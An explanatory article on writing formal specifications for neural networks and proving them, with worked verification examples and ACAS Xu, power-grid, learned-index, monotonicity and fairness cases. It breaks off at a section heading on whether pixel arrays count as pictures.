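# Which properties of neural networks can be formally specified, with structured and with unstructured inputs

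## What does it mean to specify a neural network formally?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, are set by a training procedure rather than a programmer. Neural networks recognise road signs, estimate how long an engine part will last and classify sentences. In some of these jobs a wrong output can injure people, and testing cannot rule one out because it covers only the inputs that someone tried.

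Formal verification, unlike testing, aims to prove that a network behaves as required on every input in a chosen set, even if the set is infinite. The *formal specification* is the statement to be proved. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, describes it as a rigorous mathematical account of desired behaviour that an algorithm can check.

What a specification can express depends on what the network's input numbers represent. If one of them is a car's speed, an engineer can write a condition on speed, but if they are the brightness values of a photograph, nobody knows how to write a condition on those values that means the photograph shows a pedestrian. Much of what researchers can prove about neural networks depends on this difference.

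### The verification problem

After training, the weights stay fixed and the network is a mathematical function N: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ, from n input numbers to m output numbers. A specification consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. Write N(X) for the set of all outputs that N produces from inputs in X. The network meets the specification exactly when

N(X) ⊆ Y,

so that no input in X leads to an output outside Y. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, state the problem this way for their *verifier*, a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification or to find an input that breaks it.

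Programmers call the two sets a *precondition* P and a *postcondition* Q. The specification requires that, for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(N(x)) holds. Suppose a network sets a car's brake force, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed. The precondition might be "distance below 20 metres and speed above 10 metres per second", and the postcondition "brake force at least 0.8". This specification does not restrict the brake force when the obstacle is 50 metres away. A *counterexample* is an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as the attempt to find a counterexample or to conclude that none exists.

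Here is a network small enough to check by hand:

N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU(z) means max(z, 0): it passes a positive number through and replaces a negative one by zero. Let x₁ range over [2, 3] and x₂ over [0, 1], and require an output of at least −0.5. Most verifiers read such requirements in a shared language, VNN-LIB, whose current version Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define. Without its opening line, which gives the version number, the query looks like this:

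```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input  X float64 [2])
  (declare-output Y float64 [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 2.0) (<= X[0] 3.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (< Y[0] -0.5))
```

The last line negates the requirement because a VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample. The network meets the specification if no input satisfies all the assertions.

Some postconditions have to mention the input as well as the output. For example, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark in which the output of an aircraft-taxiing network has to stay close to a linear formula in the network's inputs. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could not express this, so the benchmark's designers added a connection that copies the inputs into the output, where a postcondition can refer to them. Version 1.0 also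 assumed a single network with a single input, so people had to merge two copies of a network into one file before they could specify a requirement that compares its outputs on two inputs. Version 2.0, as Roy and colleagues define it, allows several networks, and several applications of the same network, in a single query.

### Full and partial specifications

A *full specification* defines the acceptable outputs for every input. Seshia and colleagues mention networks trained to sort lists. Sorting is fully specified by two conditions: the output is in ascending order, and it contains exactly the items of the input. A *partial specification* constrains the outputs for only some inputs, or constrains only some aspects of the outputs. Without the second condition, the sorting specification is partial, and a network that outputs only zeros for every list satisfies it. The braking specification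 has the same weakness, since a network that always brakes at full force satisfies it. A correct proof that a network meets a partial specification may therefore not show that the network does its task well.

Full specifications for neural networks are rare. Sometimes an older program already gives the right answers, as with a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks whose engineers had a look-up table of advice to compare against. Usually there is no such program. Engineers collect pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of an input and its desired output, and choose the weights w that make the average error

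L(w) = (1/k) · Σ ℓ(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ))

as small as possible over the k pairs, often with an added penalty on complicated solutions. Each term of the sum concerns one example. No term concerns an input outside the collection, and a small average does not even guarantee the right output on each example within it. So training leaves behind a function and a pile of examples, and no general statement of what the function should do.

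Lemesle and colleagues argue that nobody can define correct classification for all inputs, because that is the task people train the network to do. This reasoning does not extend to every task, since a person can define a sorted list without knowing how to sort one. It holds up better for image classification, where the specification would have to be the rule that assigns the right label to each image, and anyone who had that rule would hardly need the network. Cordeiro and colleagues similarly observe that people turn to machine learning when they have example data but no general algorithm. The statement to prove then has to come from somewhere else, such as physics, a regulation or an engineer's judgement about part of the inputs.

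### Structured and unstructured inputs

In a *structured input*, each coordinate has a known meaning, such as speed, angle or income. In an *unstructured input*, such as an image, a sound or a text, the meaning does not lie in any single coordinate. The distinction does not depend on file format. A photograph exported to a spreadsheet is still unstructured, while a table of temperatures can be saved as a picture and stay structured, provided someone knows which sensor each pixel records.

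Nor does the number of coordinates settle it, as a few of the problems that Ladner and colleagues describe make clear.

| What the network receives | How many numbers | What one number stands for | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of two aircraft | 5 | a distance, an angle or a speed | structured |
| Sensor history of a mechanical part | 400–800 | one measurement at one time step | structured |
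| Load on a power grid | 22–402 | an active or reactive load | structured |
| Encoded sentence | 30 | nothing that anyone can name | unstructured |
| Small colour photograph | 3,072 | brightness of one colour at one point | unstructured |

Another network has compressed the sentence into 30 coordinates, which is fewer numbers than most of the structured inputs use. A condition such as "coordinate 7 exceeds 0.2" doesn't correspond to anything a person would want to require of a sentence.

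Each number in a photograph has a physical meaning, so an engineer can write "the average brightness is below 10" as a formula, and a verifier can use it. But requirements on image networks are usually about things like pedestrians, tumours and stop signs, for which the engineer has no formula. Whether an input counts as structured therefore depends a little on the requirement, though for most practical requirements the answer is clear enough.

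### Writing the statement and proving it

Writing a requirement as a condition on input and output numbers and proving that a particular network meets it are largely separate difficulties, though people often confuse them.

Local robustness requires a network's decision to stay the same for every input within a given distance of one given input. This takes one line of mathematics to write, but even the best tools can fail to prove it. In tests for the 2026 competition, Kaulen gave a leading verifier 60,000 such statements about six image networks, with 1,000 seconds for each, and 2,994 runs ended without an answer. Better algorithms and faster computers would help with those statements, but not with a property that nobody can write down. For example, a verifier could bound the outputs of a very small image network over almost any set of images in moments, but nobody could supply the set of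 images that show a pedestrian.

The length of a specification is a separate and much milder problem. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the one-line robustness condition takes a couple of thousand lines in the older version of VNN-LIB, because each pixel needs its own bounds, but a script can write those lines.

### Three verdicts, and how a verifier reaches them

A verifier ends with one of three verdicts: proved, counterexample or unknown. Running out of time counts as unknown here. Verifying the two-input network above can produce all three.

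The first requirement is that the network's output be at least 0.5. The input (2, 0) gives ReLU(2) − ReLU(2) = 0, so it is a counterexample, and the network does not meet the requirement. PyRAT looks for counterexamples by random guesses and directed search before it attempts any proof.

The requirement "at least −0.5" is true, and no amount of guessing will establish it. The simplest method of proof is *interval arithmetic*, which replaces every number by a range and computes with the ranges:

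- x₁ + x₂ lies in [2 + 0, 3 + 1] = [2, 4].
- x₁ − x₂ lies in [2 − 1, 3 − 0] = [1, 3].
- Both ranges are positive, so ReLU changes neither.
- The output lies in [2 − 3, 4 − 1] = [−1, 3].

The verdict is unknown because −1 is below −0.5, but the true range is [0, 2]. Both ReLU units are *active* (their inputs are positive and pass through unchanged), so the output is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2·x₂. The interval calculation reached −1 by letting x₁ be 2 in one unit and 3 in the other. Lemesle and colleagues give a simpler example of the same error: for x in [−1, 1], intervals put x − x in [−2, 2], although it is always 0.

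Keeping track of where each quantity came from solves this problem. We can write x₁ = 2.5 + 0.5·e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5·e₂, where e₁ and e₂ each range over [−1, 1]. The units then output 3 + 0.5·e₁ + 0.5·e₂ and 2 + 0.5·e₁ − 0.5·e₂. Subtracting the second output from the first cancels e₁ and leaves 1 + e₂, which lies in [0, 2], and this proves the requirement. Sets in this form are called *zonotopes*, and PyRAT relies on them heavily.

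Zonotopes lose precision when the input to a ReLU can be either negative or positive. If x₁ ranges over [0, 1] instead, this happens to x₁ − x₂. The graph of ReLU then has a kink inside the input's range, so no single linear expression matches it, and PyRAT encloses the graph in a sloping band. For this network the band gives an output range of [−0.5, 2], while the true range is still [0, 2], so PyRAT returns "unknown" for the requirement "at least −0.25".

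*Branch and bound* handles this by splitting the problem into easier cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit is active and the output is 2·x₂. If x₁ < x₂, the second unit outputs zero and the output is x₁ + x₂. Neither expression can fall below 0, and the two cases cover all inputs, so the requirement holds. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure using a number p̂, the smallest margin by which the enclosing set satisfies the requirement. If p̂ is positive, the requirement is proved for that case. If it is negative, the verifier picks another ReLU and splits again. In the example, p̂ is −0.25 before the split and 0.25 in each case after it.

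A verifier can also split the input ranges. With x₁ back in [2, 3], one split at x₁ = 2.5 is enough for plain intervals to prove "at least −0.5", because each half now gives [−0.5, 2.5]. Splitting the range of x₂ helps much less, because the half that contains x₂ = 0 still has a lower bound of −1. PyRAT estimates the influence of each input before choosing which range to split.

Zonotopes alone left 169 of 186 properties of the aircraft networks, which have five inputs, unknown. Splitting the input ranges reduced that to 8. For an image network with 3,072 inputs, a refined kind of zonotope left 80 of 100 robustness statements unknown. Splitting the input ranges resolved none of those 80, but splitting on ReLUs resolved 24, because a single ReLU often depends on many pixels, while narrowing the range of one pixel among thousands barely changes the bounds.

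### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true. The methods above are sound in principle, because the set they compute always contains N(X), so if that set fits inside Y, N(X) does too. A verifier is *complete* if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Interval arithmetic is not complete, even when the input set is cut into smaller pieces. For example, the small network's output is at least 0 when x₁ is in [2, 3], but interval arithmetic cannot prove this. Any piece that touches x₂ = 0 and in which x₁ varies by w gets a lower bound of −w, so some piece stays unknown however finely the set is cut. Splitting on ReLUs is complete for networks whose only non-linear steps are ReLUs. Once every unit has a fixed sign, the network is linear and a verifier can treat it exactly. The number of cases is finite, though it may double with each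 unit.

These claims are about methods, but the verifiers that implement them have bugs. The competition's scoring accounts for this by giving 10 points for a correct verdict and none for unknown, and deducting 150 for an incorrect result. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and the organisers counted one incorrect result against it. Another entrant, Agate, had 955 incorrect results, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

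A low count of incorrect results is limited evidence that a tool is sound. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so a false proof tends to be discovered only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox infers its "proved" verdicts from sampled outputs, and its developer says it is unsound, yet it has only two recorded incorrect results.

Rounding causes a further problem, because most proofs concern real numbers, while computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. PyRAT can widen each bound to allow for its own rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor, but not on a graphics card. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample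 must meet the precondition exactly. If its output breaks the postcondition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against another tool's proof.

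## What can be specified when every input is a measured quantity?

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks one nearby aircraft and advises its own aircraft to fly on or turn. Its networks take distances, angles and speeds as inputs, so an engineer who knows when a turn is necessary can write that condition as a formula. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten such formulas in *Reluplex* and tried to prove them. Developers of verifiers still test their tools on the same ten.

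### Five inputs, five scores and 45 networks

ACAS Xu began as a look-up table that lists the best advice for each combination of measurements. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so its engineers trained neural networks to replace it. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes, and each takes five numbers as input.

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
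|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder | feet |
| θ | direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading | radians |
| ψ | the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own heading | radians |
| v_own | the aircraft's own speed | feet per second |
| v_int | the intruder's speed | feet per second |

The angles run anticlockwise from −π to π, so a positive θ means that the intruder is on the left.

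Two further quantities determine which network is used. The previous advice has five possible values, and the engineers chose nine values between 0 and 100 seconds for τ, the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. Each combination has its own network, so there are 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers.

A network outputs five scores, one for each advisory: clear of conflict (no turn is needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The system gives the advisory with the *lowest* score, so a low score for clear of conflict means the aircraft probably doesn't need to turn.

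### Three of the ten properties

Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself. The score for clear of conflict, written y_COC, must then stay below a fixed threshold:

ρ ≥ 55947.691 ∧ v_own ≥ 1145 ∧ v_int ≤ 60 ⟹ y_COC ≤ 1500

The sign ∧ means "and", and ⟹ means "implies". In metric units, the intruder is at least 17 kilometres away and flies at no more than 18 metres per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 349 metres per second or more. The formula does not restrict the angles, so it has to hold for an intruder in any direction and on any heading.

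Property 2 has the same precondition, and requires that clear of conflict is never the worst of the five options:

ρ ≥ 55947.691 ∧ v_own ≥ 1145 ∧ v_int ≤ 60 ⟹ y_COC ≤ max(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR)

The four scores on the right belong to the weak and strong turns to either side.

Property 3 describes an intruder straight ahead that is flying towards the aircraft. Clear of conflict must not be the best option:

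1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 ∧ −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 ∧ ψ ≥ 3.10 ∧ v_own ≥ 980 ∧ v_int ≥ 960 ⟹ y_COC > min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR)

The bound on θ keeps the intruder within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead. A ψ close to π means it is flying in nearly the opposite direction.

Someone who understands aircraft encounters could write all of these formulas before training began, without knowing how the networks work. The same formulas would apply unchanged to a network of a different design.

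### What Reluplex proved, refuted and left open

Proving the formulas was much harder than writing them. Katz and colleagues first tried general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit on each. Two logic solvers, Z3 and CVC4, answered none, and Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear optimisation, answered three. Their own tool, Reluplex, answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

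Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. Simplex starts from a trial assignment of values and repairs one violated inequality after another until all of them hold or no repair is possible. Reluplex also lets a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function, then repairs them. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after five repairs of that unit. Splitting 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but the nested splits were always well under 300 levels deep, because fixing a few units often determined the rest.

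The table gives the results for all ten properties. Times are totals over the networks for which Reluplex reached a verdict.

| Property | Situation | Required output | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distant, much slower intruder | clear-of-conflict score at most 1500 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2 | distant, much slower intruder | clear of conflict not the worst option | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
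| 3 | intruder straight ahead and approaching | clear of conflict not the best option | 42 proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way | clear of conflict not the best option | 42 proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | near intruder approaching from the left | strong right | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | intruder sufficiently far away | clear of conflict | proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | large vertical separation | no strong turn | timed out | – |
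| 8 | large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | clear of conflict or weak left | refuted | 11 hours |
| 9 | nearby intruder, previous advice weak right | strong left | proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | far-away intruder | clear of conflict | proved | 5.5 hours |

Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network. Altogether, Reluplex proved 130 of 171 statements, refuted 36 and left 5 open, in about ten days of computing. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed and monitored the accumulated rounding error, but they say this does not guarantee soundness, so there is slight doubt about the 130 proofs.

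The refutations of property 2 arose because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advice. If that advice was a turn, a network may go on preferring a turn even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, so the mistake was in the specification. For property 8, the counterexample was an input on which the network departed from the look-up table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network. The verifier returned the same result in both cases, and people who knew the system had to decide whether to change the network or the formula.

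This matters more when a tool changes networks automatically. In *SpecRepair*, Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) turn each postcondition into a number that is negative exactly when the network violates it. For property 1 the number is 1500 − y_COC. For property 2 it is the largest of the other four scores minus y_COC. An optimiser searches the inputs that satisfy the precondition for ones that make the number negative. Training then resumes with a penalty on those inputs, and the original examples are included to preserve accuracy. When the search finds no more counterexamples, a verifier checks the new network, and any counterexample it finds starts another round. The method can fix real errors, but one of the two properties used as illustrations is property 2. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues describe its violations as unsafe, although Katz and colleagues had reported four years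 earlier that the behaviour was acceptable.

### The same benchmark since 2017

The annual verification competition uses a slightly larger set than the original, with 186 statements. It checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2025 time limit as 116 seconds per statement. Reluplex took more than two and a half hours on average for each proof of property 1. Some of the difference is due to hardware, since many newer tools run on graphics cards.

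All seven tools that competed in 2025 entered the ACAS Xu benchmark. α,β-CROWN earned 1,600 points over 16 benchmarks under the scoring that allowed for small rounding differences. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, so no competitor can have beaten α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu. In the tests described earlier, PyRAT left only 8 of the 186 statements unsettled once it split the input ranges. In 2026, all 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues list also entered the benchmark, including one whose developer had kept it simple to find out which benchmarks have become too easy.

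Other signs suggest that these proofs have become routine. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, part of the documentation for a 2026 software release, takes users through the whole set as one step of a tutorial. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University deliberately made some ACAS Xu problems harder. As Kaulen and colleagues describe it, Li and Nguyen's program rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLU units whose sign is uncertain, which forces a verifier to split more often.

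Proving properties is no longer the main obstacle for networks of this size, with five inputs and 300 units. It is still unclear whether the ten properties specify enough of the networks' required behavior.

### What the ten properties leave uncovered

Property 7 ranges over distances up to 60,760 feet, all angles, own speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds up to 1,200. If we take this as the whole input space, the other properties cover only a small part of it. Property 1's distance condition keeps 7.9% of the range and its two speed conditions keep 5% each, so the property covers 0.02% of the space. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million. Property 4 requires ψ to be exactly 0, so the region it covers has zero volume.

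For 40 of the 45 networks, only properties 1 to 4 apply. One of these networks could therefore satisfy all the properties that apply to it and still give absurd advice on more than 99.9% of its input space by volume. Volume is a crude measure, because close encounters matter most and occupy a small part of the space, but the properties also leave some close encounters unconstrained.

Property 3, for example, has a formula much narrower than the sentence it is supposed to express. The sentence is about an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching, but the formula covers only distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, so it excludes an intruder at 1,400 feet. It also requires ψ ≥ 3.10. Since headings run from −π to π, this excludes an intruder with ψ = −3.12, which is also flying almost straight at the aircraft, only about a degree to the other side of head-on. Two aircraft approaching each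 other at a combined 1,940 feet per second cover 1,800 feet in less than a second, and a turn of 3 degrees per second achieves very little in that time. An engineer would presumably care more about the advice given ten or twenty seconds earlier, which property 3 does not constrain.

The postconditions are also loose. Property 1 limits one score but does not require it to be the lowest, so a network can satisfy the property and still advise a strong turn. Property 3 excludes clear of conflict but permits any of the four turns. Property 7 covers every input of its network but rules out only strong turns.

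Writing more formulas can close these gaps, which is tedious but possible because every input has a name and a unit. None of the formulas would show that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision, because that depends on how both aircraft move afterwards.

### The look-up table as a full specification

The original look-up table can serve as a full specification of the ACAS Xu networks. Lemesle and colleagues give the formula, which they take from work by Damour and colleagues:

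∀x ⊆ ℝ⁵, N(x) ⊆ LUT(x)

Here N(x) stands for the network's decisions rather than its scores, and LUT is the look-up table. Each x is a region of the input space, and the formula requires the network to give only advice that the table gives somewhere in that region. If the table gives only one piece of advice in the region, the network must give the same advice. If the region crosses the border between "weak left" and "clear of conflict", the network may give either. This tolerance is useful because the table's advice changes in steps while the network's output changes continuously, and their borders will hardly ever coincide exactly.

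A verifier can check the regions one at a time, each with an ordinary precondition and postcondition. It would have to check a great many regions, but together they would cover all the inputs that the ten properties leave out.

Such a proof would have limited meaning for two reasons. First, the table itself may be wrong. Its designers obtained it by solving an optimisation problem that weighs the risk of a mid-air collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts, using a model of uncertain measurements and aircraft behaviour. A network that matches the table inherits any mistake in that model. Second, the network may sometimes be better than the table. Katz and colleagues mention that the networks can outperform the table in places because they are continuous. Such an improvement would count as a violation of a specification that requires agreement with the table.

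The table is more than 600 times the size of the networks it specifies, and people wanted the networks because the table was too big to carry. Such a table is feasible only because there are few inputs. If each input can take ten values, a table has 100,000 entries for five inputs and 10⁴⁰⁰ for 400 inputs.

### Power grids, database indexes and worn parts

Other fields with measured inputs show the same pattern, although the requirements come from different places. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the designers' specifications for several competition benchmarks.

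In an electric grid, operators have to decide how much each generator should produce so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost, a calculation known as optimal power flow. The exact calculation takes time, so researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory trained networks to predict its result from the loads on the grid. They specify four requirements:

- At each node of the grid, the net power equals the sum of the flows in the lines that meet there.
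- The flow on each line stays within the line's limits.
- Each generator's output stays within its limits.
- The voltage stays within its limits.

Write V₁ to V₄ for the amounts by which a prediction breaks each kind of requirement. For a load profile d₀ that is known to have a valid solution, the specification takes the form

every load in d is within δ of its value in d₀ ⟹ V_k(d, N(d)) ≤ t_k

where t_k is the permitted violation for the k-th requirement. Here the laws of electricity and the ratings of the equipment supply the postcondition. Nobody has to know the correct answer to check whether a proposed answer is physically possible, which is a considerable advantage over image classification. The specification is still partial, since none of the four requirements concerns cost. And the particular values of δ and t_k have no deep engineering meaning. The designers adjusted them until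 a simple search for counterexamples stopped succeeding easily, and they concede that their changes in load do not exactly follow physical laws.

Databases offer a case that comes closer to a full specification. An index tells a database where to find the record with a given key, and a *learned index* is a network that predicts the position. Its specification is a list of pairs of intervals:

key ∈ [l_j, u_j] ⟹ N(key) ∈ [a_j, b_j], for each pair j

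The right positions are known because the records are already in storage. If the key intervals cover every key, the list fixes the acceptable output everywhere, up to the permitted error. The list has to change whenever inserted records shift the positions. The benchmark also simplifies the system. A real learned index is a tree of networks in which one network's prediction selects the next network. The competition format could not conveniently handle that selection, so the benchmark uses one larger network instead. A proof about that network does not directly apply to the tree.

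The third example comes from aircraft maintenance. Collins Aerospace, an equipment manufacturer, supplied three networks that read a history of sensor measurements from a mechanical part and estimate how much longer the part will last. With 400 to 800 measurements per input, no engineer can say what the right estimate is for each history, and no table could list them all. The company wrote three sorts of requirement:

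- *If-then*: when the measurements lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.
- *Robustness*: when between 2 and 16 of the measurements in a recorded history change by 5% to 40%, the estimate must stay stable.
- *Monotonicity*: when measurements shift by 5% to 20% in a given direction, the estimate must move the right way.

The if-then requirements resemble the ACAS Xu properties. Robustness and monotonicity requirements compare the estimate for a recorded history with the estimates for altered versions of it. An engineer who does not know the correct lifetime of a worn bearing may still know that stronger vibration should not lengthen the estimate. Requirements of this kind can be specified in many cases where nobody can define the correct output.

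### Monotonicity and individual fairness

A relational property compares a network's outputs on two or more inputs. Take a network that scores loan applications, where a higher score makes approval more likely. The bank has no formula for the right score. It can nevertheless require that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the score. This is *monotonicity* in income. If income is coordinate i, the requirement is

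for all x, x′: x′_i ≥ x_i and x′_j = x_j for every j ≠ i ⟹ N(x′) ≥ N(x)

The statement covers all pairs of applicants who differ only in income, including applicants who appear in no data set. Kaulen and colleagues describe a similar requirement for networks that estimate how many records a database query will return. A query for people aged 30 to 50 must return at least as many records as a query for people aged 30 to 40. If a network's estimates for the two queries break this rule, we know that at least one of them is wrong without counting the records.

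*Individual fairness* requires that a network treat similar people similarly. In its simplest form, two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, must get the same decision. With the protected attribute as coordinate p:

for all x, x′: x′_j = x_j for every j ≠ p ⟹ decision(N(x′)) = decision(N(x))

A broader form also allows small differences in the other coordinates, such as 10 euros of income. It has to limit how much the score changes, rather than forbid any change in the decision, because some applicants will be just above the bank's cut-off and others just below it, wherever the bank sets it. Some verifiers support fairness directly. Lemesle and colleagues mention Libra, which was built for this purpose. The 2026 version of NNV, an academic verifier, also supports it.

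A proof of the simple form doesn't rule out discrimination through other features. Suppose the network also receives an applicant's occupation, and some occupations consist almost entirely of women. The network can score those occupations low and still meet the formula, since the formula compares only applicants with the same occupation. People who want to exclude this have to specify which other features may legitimately influence the decision, a legal and moral question that a verifier can't settle.

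In computer security, monotonicity can describe what an attacker is able to do. Suppose a malware detector's inputs are counts taken from a program file, such as calls to sensitive system functions and passages of ordinary text. An attacker can easily add harmless text, but removing the calls that do the damage is difficult because the malware would stop working. The engineer can therefore require that the malware score never falls when the amount of harmless text rises. Proving this would rule out every attack that only adds harmless text, in any amount. Attacks that replace one system call with another that has the same effect would need a separate property.

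### Running two copies side by side

Monotonicity and fairness compare a network's outputs on two related inputs, but the basic form of a specification covers only one input and its output. The usual solution is to build a larger network from two copies of the original with the same weights, one receiving x and the other x′. A verifier can process this as a single network with a longer input. The precondition states how x and x′ are related, and the postcondition compares the two outputs.

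The two-input network from the previous section can illustrate the procedure:

N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Let it score loan applications. Say that x₁ is income, between 0 and 1 in suitable units, and x₂ is savings minus debts, between −1 and 1. We want to know whether the score can fall when income rises from x₁ to x₁′ while x₂ stays the same. The combined network has three inputs, x₁, x₁′ and x₂, and it computes

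D = N(x₁′, x₂) − N(x₁, x₂)

The requirement is that D ≥ 0 whenever x₁′ ≥ x₁.

The property fails for an applicant with x₂ = −1, who is deep in debt. The network outputs ReLU(−1) − ReLU(1) = −1 for an income of 0 and ReLU(0) − ReLU(2) = −2 for an income of 1. So D is −1, and earning more lowers the network's output for this applicant. The bank can read the two inputs in this counterexample as a pair of loan applications.

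Now restrict the precondition to applicants without net debts, so that x₂ lies between 0 and 1. The first ReLU in each copy is then always active. The second is active when income is at least x₂, which gives a score of 2·x₂, and otherwise inactive, which gives income plus x₂. Splitting on the second ReLU in both copies produces four cases:

- Both incomes are at least x₂. Both scores are 2·x₂, and D = 0.
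- Both incomes are below x₂. Then D = x₁′ − x₁, which is at least 0 by the precondition.
- Only the higher income x₁′ reaches x₂. Then D = 2·x₂ − (x₁ + x₂) = x₂ − x₁, which is positive.
- Only the lower income x₁ reaches x₂. This contradicts x₁′ ≥ x₁, so the case cannot occur.

D is never negative, and the network is monotone in income for these applicants.

The proof works because it tracks what the two copies have in common. If a verifier bounds each copy separately, it can show only that both scores lie between 0 and 2, and therefore that D lies between −2 and 2. PyRAT's developers say the tool could handle such problems in the 2026 competition because its zonotopes record how quantities depend on shared inputs.

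The main drawback of using two copies of a network is size. Two copies of an ACAS Xu network have 600 ReLU units, so the number of possible combinations of active and inactive units rises from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰. The precondition is also wide, since x can be almost any input. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used two copies to state a robustness condition for all inputs at once, but they proved it only for small networks. Tools have improved since then, and the 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity problems on ACAS Xu networks, with about 100 seconds for each.

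### Named features and the language of specifications

All these relational statements depend on each input coordinate representing a named quantity. For example, we can construct "the same applicant with a higher income" by copying the applicant's row and increasing one entry. We can't construct "the same photograph with an older pedestrian" this way, because thousands of pixels would change together and nobody can write down how.

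Names alone are not quite enough, because features can depend on one another. A bank's data may contain income, debt and the ratio of debt to income. If x′ has a higher income than x and the same ratio and debt, it describes an applicant who cannot exist. A verifier might then report a violation that no real applicant could cause, or a requirement that matters for real applicants might go unchecked because the precondition holds the ratio fixed. The precondition should say that the ratio changes with income:

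ratio′ · income′ = debt′

This multiplies two inputs, so it isn't a linear condition, and until recently the standard language for verifiers had no room for it.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could bound inputs and outputs, which was enough for the ACAS Xu properties and for robustness around a single image. A specification could cover only a single application of one network, and Ladner and colleagues note that the format could not properly express linear arithmetic constraints. It also lacked a precisely defined syntax and a shared parser for reading specification files, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools differed slightly in which files they accepted as valid.

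People worked around these limits by moving parts of the specification into the network. Checking whether a predicted power-flow solution obeys the grid's equations requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB did not have. The power-flow benchmark therefore attaches a second component to the network to calculate the violations, leaving only a simple bound in the specification file. This works, but a mistake in the attached component is a mistake in the specification, and a reader who looks only at the file will not see it.

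Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and type checking, and it allows non-linear operations. Its developers also supplied parsers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track came in both versions. Four benchmarks in the second track, including the monotonicity problems and a set about adaptive cruise control, came only in version 2.0. The tools could read most of the version 2.0 files. When a tool did not support a construct, it used the version 1.0 file instead, but those four benchmarks have no such file.

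## Why can "there is a pedestrian in this image" not be written as a formula?

A bank can write "the same applicant with a higher income" because income has its own place in the input. The maker of a self-driving car would like to write something equally plain about what its camera sees. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, spell out the wish: for any image that contains pedestrians, whatever the weather or the camera angle, the car detects and avoids all of them. Avoiding them depends on the rest of the car. The part that concerns the network is

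for all x: Ped(x) ⟹ N(x) = "pedestrian"

Ped(x) stands for a condition on pixel values that holds exactly when the picture shows a pedestrian. Nobody has such a condition to put there. But "nobody can write it" could mean any of three things:

- *Impossible in principle*: no such formula exists.
- *Impossible at a usable size*: correct formulas exist, but all of them are too long to write down or compute with.
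- *Unavailable without solving the task*: a formula of reasonable length may exist, but finding it means solving pedestrian recognition.

People who work on verification don't always say whether they mean that such a formula is very hard to write or impossible. Seshia and colleagues, for instance, call a formal specification of human-like perception "very hard, if not impossible".

### Which arrays of numbers are pictures?

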